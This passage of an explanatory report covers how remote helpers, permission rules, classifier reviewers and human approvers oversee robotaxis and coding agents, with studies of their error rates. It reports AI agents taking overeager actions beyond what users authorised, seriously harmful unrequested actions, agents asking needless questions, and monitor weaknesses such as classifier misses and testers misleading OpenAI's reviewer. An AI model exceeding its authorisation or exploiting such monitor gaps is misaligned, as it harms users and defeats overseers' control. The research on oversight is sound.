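Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. At Aurora, Waymo and Zoox, the vehicle's software decides whether to follow advice from remote staff. If nobody responds to an Aurora truck, it is designed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

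Waymo reported about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. It said the average time between a request and the answer was "a matter of seconds" but gave no exact figure. The car keeps driving while it waits and resolves most requests itself before the helper answers. From a reviewer's point of view, most requests are therefore false alarms, but asking early means a helper is already responding if the car does need one.

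The ratio of remote assistants to cars doesn't show how often the cars need help. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* treats it as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without help. But with 70 assistants on duty at all times, they would work a total of 11,760 hours a week. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 1.4 million requests a week, or about 3.5 for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. The ratio is consistent with anything from almost no requests to several per trip.

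All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request remote help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argued that the figure would reveal trade secrets and is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. On 31 March 2026, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that Markey had asked federal safety officials to investigate.

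The companies were more open about transmission delays. Waymo's typical one-way delay was 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, while May Mobility, another of the seven, reported 100 to 140 milliseconds. Markey's office considers the variation a safety risk. It could be one when someone is driving a car remotely, but an extra tenth of a second adds little when a helper takes several seconds to understand a scene and answer a question.

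A wrong answer from a remote helper can matter much more than a slow one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was picking up children. The car prompted a remote helper to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

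Investigators can't tell how much of the error was the helper's without knowing what the car would have done if nobody had answered. The car had asked for help at the right moment and had already taken the right action, so the helper seems to have reversed a correct decision. But the car might have passed the bus anyway. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall to fix software that could make its cars stop for a school bus and then drive on, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

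In other emergencies, a remote helper may get involved only afterwards. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student on foot, causing minor injuries. In the NTSB account, a remote helper first appears after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb. The account doesn't establish whether the car had asked for help beforehand, but Waymo says that such requests aren't designed to help avoid collisions in real time. A remote helper can prevent a crash only if the danger develops slowly enough for the car to ask for help and get an answer.

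## How people review the actions of software agents

Many software agents, unlike a moving car, can wait for a person to approve an action, but it is hard to decide which actions to ask about. Some teams avoid the problem by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In longer runs, an agent can stop because a fixed rule requires approval, because a second model rates the action as too risky, or because the agent has a question.

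### Fixed rules

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can stop for all three reasons. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, as of late 2026, describes a Manual mode that asks before most file edits, commands and network requests. Users can add rules to always allow, block or ask about particular commands. Anthropic explains elsewhere that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in a prompt can change what the model attempts but can't override them.

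Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies on a sandbox that limits the files and networks it can reach. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. It needs approval to go further, which a user can give once or for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a three-level system in Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

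Fixed rules are predictable, but they usually depend on the type of action and not on its circumstances. The same command can delete a scratch file or the only copy of an experiment. In Codex's default sandbox, the agent with the full disk could have deleted the experiment without asking for approval if the directory was inside the chosen folder.

Users also weaken rules that interrupt them too often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule to pre-approve shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) found that a sizable minority of users allowed every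 command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program it writes.

### A second model as the reviewer

Both companies now offer a mode in which a model answers most approval requests. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and by late November it was the default for interactive sessions on nearly all plans. It handles each action in a fixed order:

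1. The user's own rules apply first, except that auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow almost any command.
2. Reading files and editing those in the working folder normally go ahead without review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the action.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outsiders, changing live systems and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

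Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and only the actions it flags get a slower check with written reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and a malicious web page can't give the classifier instructions directly. But the classifier also has less information about the situation. In the full-disk case, the rule about existing files might have stopped the deletion, but the classifier would not have received a listing of the directory's contents.

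Codex's version, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Its reviewer does receive tool outputs and can look up missing information. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so people had to answer three requests instead of 720.

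### What the classifiers miss

The developers measured two kinds of classifier error: blocking safe actions and missing overeager ones, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Classifier | Test actions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
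| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% blocked |
| Codex | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% missed |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary mistakes, but it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

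The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but would have blocked 8.5% of safe ones. Per 10,000 safe actions, it would have raised 850 false alarms instead of 40. Anthropic accepted the additional misses to avoid these interruptions.

Both developers were testing their own products, and warn against relying on them completely. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI's testers misled its reviewer into approving some commands, and the reviewer never checks actions that stay inside the sandbox.

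### How users change with experience

Anthropic studied users' habits before auto mode became the default, in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, that share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

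Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving individual actions and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes these users less favorably, as granting more freedom without intervening much more often. The increase in interventions doesn't show that experienced users pay closer attention, because it has other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. New users who approve each action can also reject a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt.

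The agent's questions are another source of oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

Few of these stops were meant to prevent harm. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and it stopped to get approval for an action only 11% of the time. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Auto mode may also have changed this pattern, because it encourages Claude to keep working without asking for clarification.

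### Execute, ask or refuse

A guard that labels each action only safe or unsafe treats an unclear request in the same way as an attack. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small language model to choose between three responses: execute the action, ask the user, or refuse. Their labels follow fourteen patterns, which they call triggers:

| Decision | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Execute | Only reading data; a small, contained change; an action whose target an earlier step has made clear; a routine, reversible change that might break links |
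| Ask | A missing detail, such as a payment amount; unclear authority; a single irreversible action with a large effect; a target that could be several things; an unchecked assumption about the current situation |
| Refuse | Leaking data; tampering with audit records; stealing credentials; harming a particular person; disabling or deleting things in bulk to disrupt a service |

The guard assesses an action by its stakes and by whether the user's intention is clear. It doesn't use the agent's confidence, so it can stop a confident agent that is about to pay one of two suppliers with similar names. But the guard can't detect a problem that isn't evident from the task, the earlier steps, the stored information about the user or the proposed action.

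The training data came from agents carrying out tasks on working copies of office software, including chat, file sharing and health records. Two language models labelled every step, and the researchers decided the cases where the models disagreed. The researchers also checked the whole test set by hand and report 92% agreement. Some examples included a description of the user's preferences, because an agent may need to ask one user about a routine change that another has approved in advance.

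On 1,436 test steps, the guard chose the right response 91.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general models. The general models had instructions but no training on these labels, so part of the guard's lead probably comes from learning the researchers' conventions.

The researchers kept an email service out of training to test the guard on it. The guard's accuracy on this service was 85.4%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. It asked unnecessarily on 16.5% of the steps it should have executed, up from 5.1% on the services used in training. It went ahead on 7.7% of the steps where it should have asked, up from 5.0%. The email test had only 198 steps, so these rates are approximate.

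Even the lower rate of unnecessary questions could be a burden in practice, because when few actions need a question, most of the questions asked are unnecessary. About a third of the test steps called for a question, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. If only 100 of 10,000 actions needed one, the guard would ask about 95 necessary questions and 500 unnecessary ones. With the error rate from the email system, it would ask about 1,600 unnecessary ones.

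A deployer can lower the guard's threshold so that it asks users fewer unnecessary questions, but it then lets more doubtful actions through. The threshold that best balanced these two errors was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Chen and colleagues compared the guard's choices with labels, and no user answered its questions, so the results don't show whether people would answer them well.

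### Experiments with human reviewers

The largest of the recent studies suggests that people can be very poor at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them that it measured how they handled permission prompts. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so having them review everything it allowed would have raised the number caught from 937 to at most 943.

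The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely explanation, as with drivers who miss more hazards late in an automated drive. But testers who approve everything quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so those who got that far may have been less careful from the start.

If 13.6% were a reviewer's recovery rate, asking for approval would be much less valuable. In the earlier example of a payment to an ambiguous recipient, the value of a review would fall from 4.23 to about 0.25. At a rate of 5%, it would be negative. However, the testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose and may not have known what the command would damage. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they rejected safe commands, so the disruption rate is unknown.

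Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people with more time to check. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. They could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that code could pass those checks and still be wrong.

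Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 79% of their misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A second review triggered only by low confidence would therefore have skipped most of the misses. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect.

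Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second half. People plausibly check more carefully after learning what they missed, though practice may also have contributed. Reviewers at work may never get this kind of feedback on the bad actions they approve.

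Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Eleven defects is a very small sample, and overall people caught about 40% of the defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that half of the study.

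A better display does not necessarily help people find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants supervised three tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts were wrong. One participant believed a record stating that the agent had added three items to a food order, but the order contained only two.

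The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. People found the most errors with a summary that set out the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In the third study, a new display built on these findings helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When people using the new display missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old one. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

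None of these studies randomly assigned people to receive a few selective prompts or frequent ones, so they can't settle which works better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires as prompts accumulate. In the model, prompting the reviewer more often improves oversight up to a point and then makes it worse. Because this result depends on the assumed fatigue, Turan presents it as a reason to run a study with people.

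### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's engineering account, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. One explanation is that people stop checking the prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider this "approval fatigue" a core weakness of confirmation prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to do their own task while judging whether the agent's next step is accurate and safe.

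The other explanation is that most of the actions are fine. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approved 99% of the requests it received. On Anthropic's public API, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. Users of Claude Code also rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, so they don't approve everything out of habit. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just mean that they want it changed.

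The approval rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts ask the user to approve harmful actions. An attentive user might reject all ten, along with 290 harmless actions that they don't want. An inattentive user might reject one harmful action and 299 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of prompts, but the inattentive user lets nine harmful actions through.

Three kinds of data would help:

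- **Catch rates in real work.** A developer could occasionally replace a prompt with a harmful one that can't run, as in Anthropic's study, but in users' own projects and with their consent. The developer would also need to measure how often they reject safe actions.
- **Independent checks of approved actions.** Experts could review a random sample and decide which ones the user should have stopped. If one in 1,000 were harmful, they would have to check about 1,000 to find a single example, so planting prompts would be much quicker.
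- **A randomised comparison of prompt frequency.** If people who received fewer prompts caught a larger share of the same planted commands, that would be strong evidence that frequent prompts reduce attention.

Such a comparison would have to run for weeks or months because habits take time to form. In the review by Moghaddam and Alipour, only 11 of 50 works on collaboration between people and AI observed more than one episode.

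Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with people missing harmful actions they are asked to approve. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the mode, because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

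### Matching checks to stakes and reversibility

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes matching the strength of monitoring to three factors. The first is the stakes, which are high when an agent handles sensitive personal data and low when it schedules meetings. The second is reversibility, since an agent can't easily take back a payment or a deletion. The third is what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. Automated monitors would watch the agent before, during and across its actions, and either stop it or alert a person when something looks wrong.

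This approach would reserve human attention for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, much like the importance scores used in games. But the categories are too broad to determine whether a particular action needs review. The report lists overwriting data as irreversible, yet coding agents routinely overwrite files, and version control can often restore them easily. The agent may also be unlikely to make a mistake even when the stakes are high, as in the earlier example of deleting valuable files.

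The Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. SAFETY SENTRY took 1.57 seconds to review each step, while the agent took 3.75 seconds to produce one. Human review adds to the cost, and the amount of review needed can differ between systems that perform almost equally well alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

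Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should instead focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Its study of paid testers supports the advice against requiring approval for every action, although the company also benefits from rules that let its agents work without interruption. The ability to monitor and intervene offers little protection when an agent makes an irreversible mistake in a single step, because the person would have to notice the problem and interrupt before the command finished. For those actions, the agent still has to wait for approval from a person or another model.
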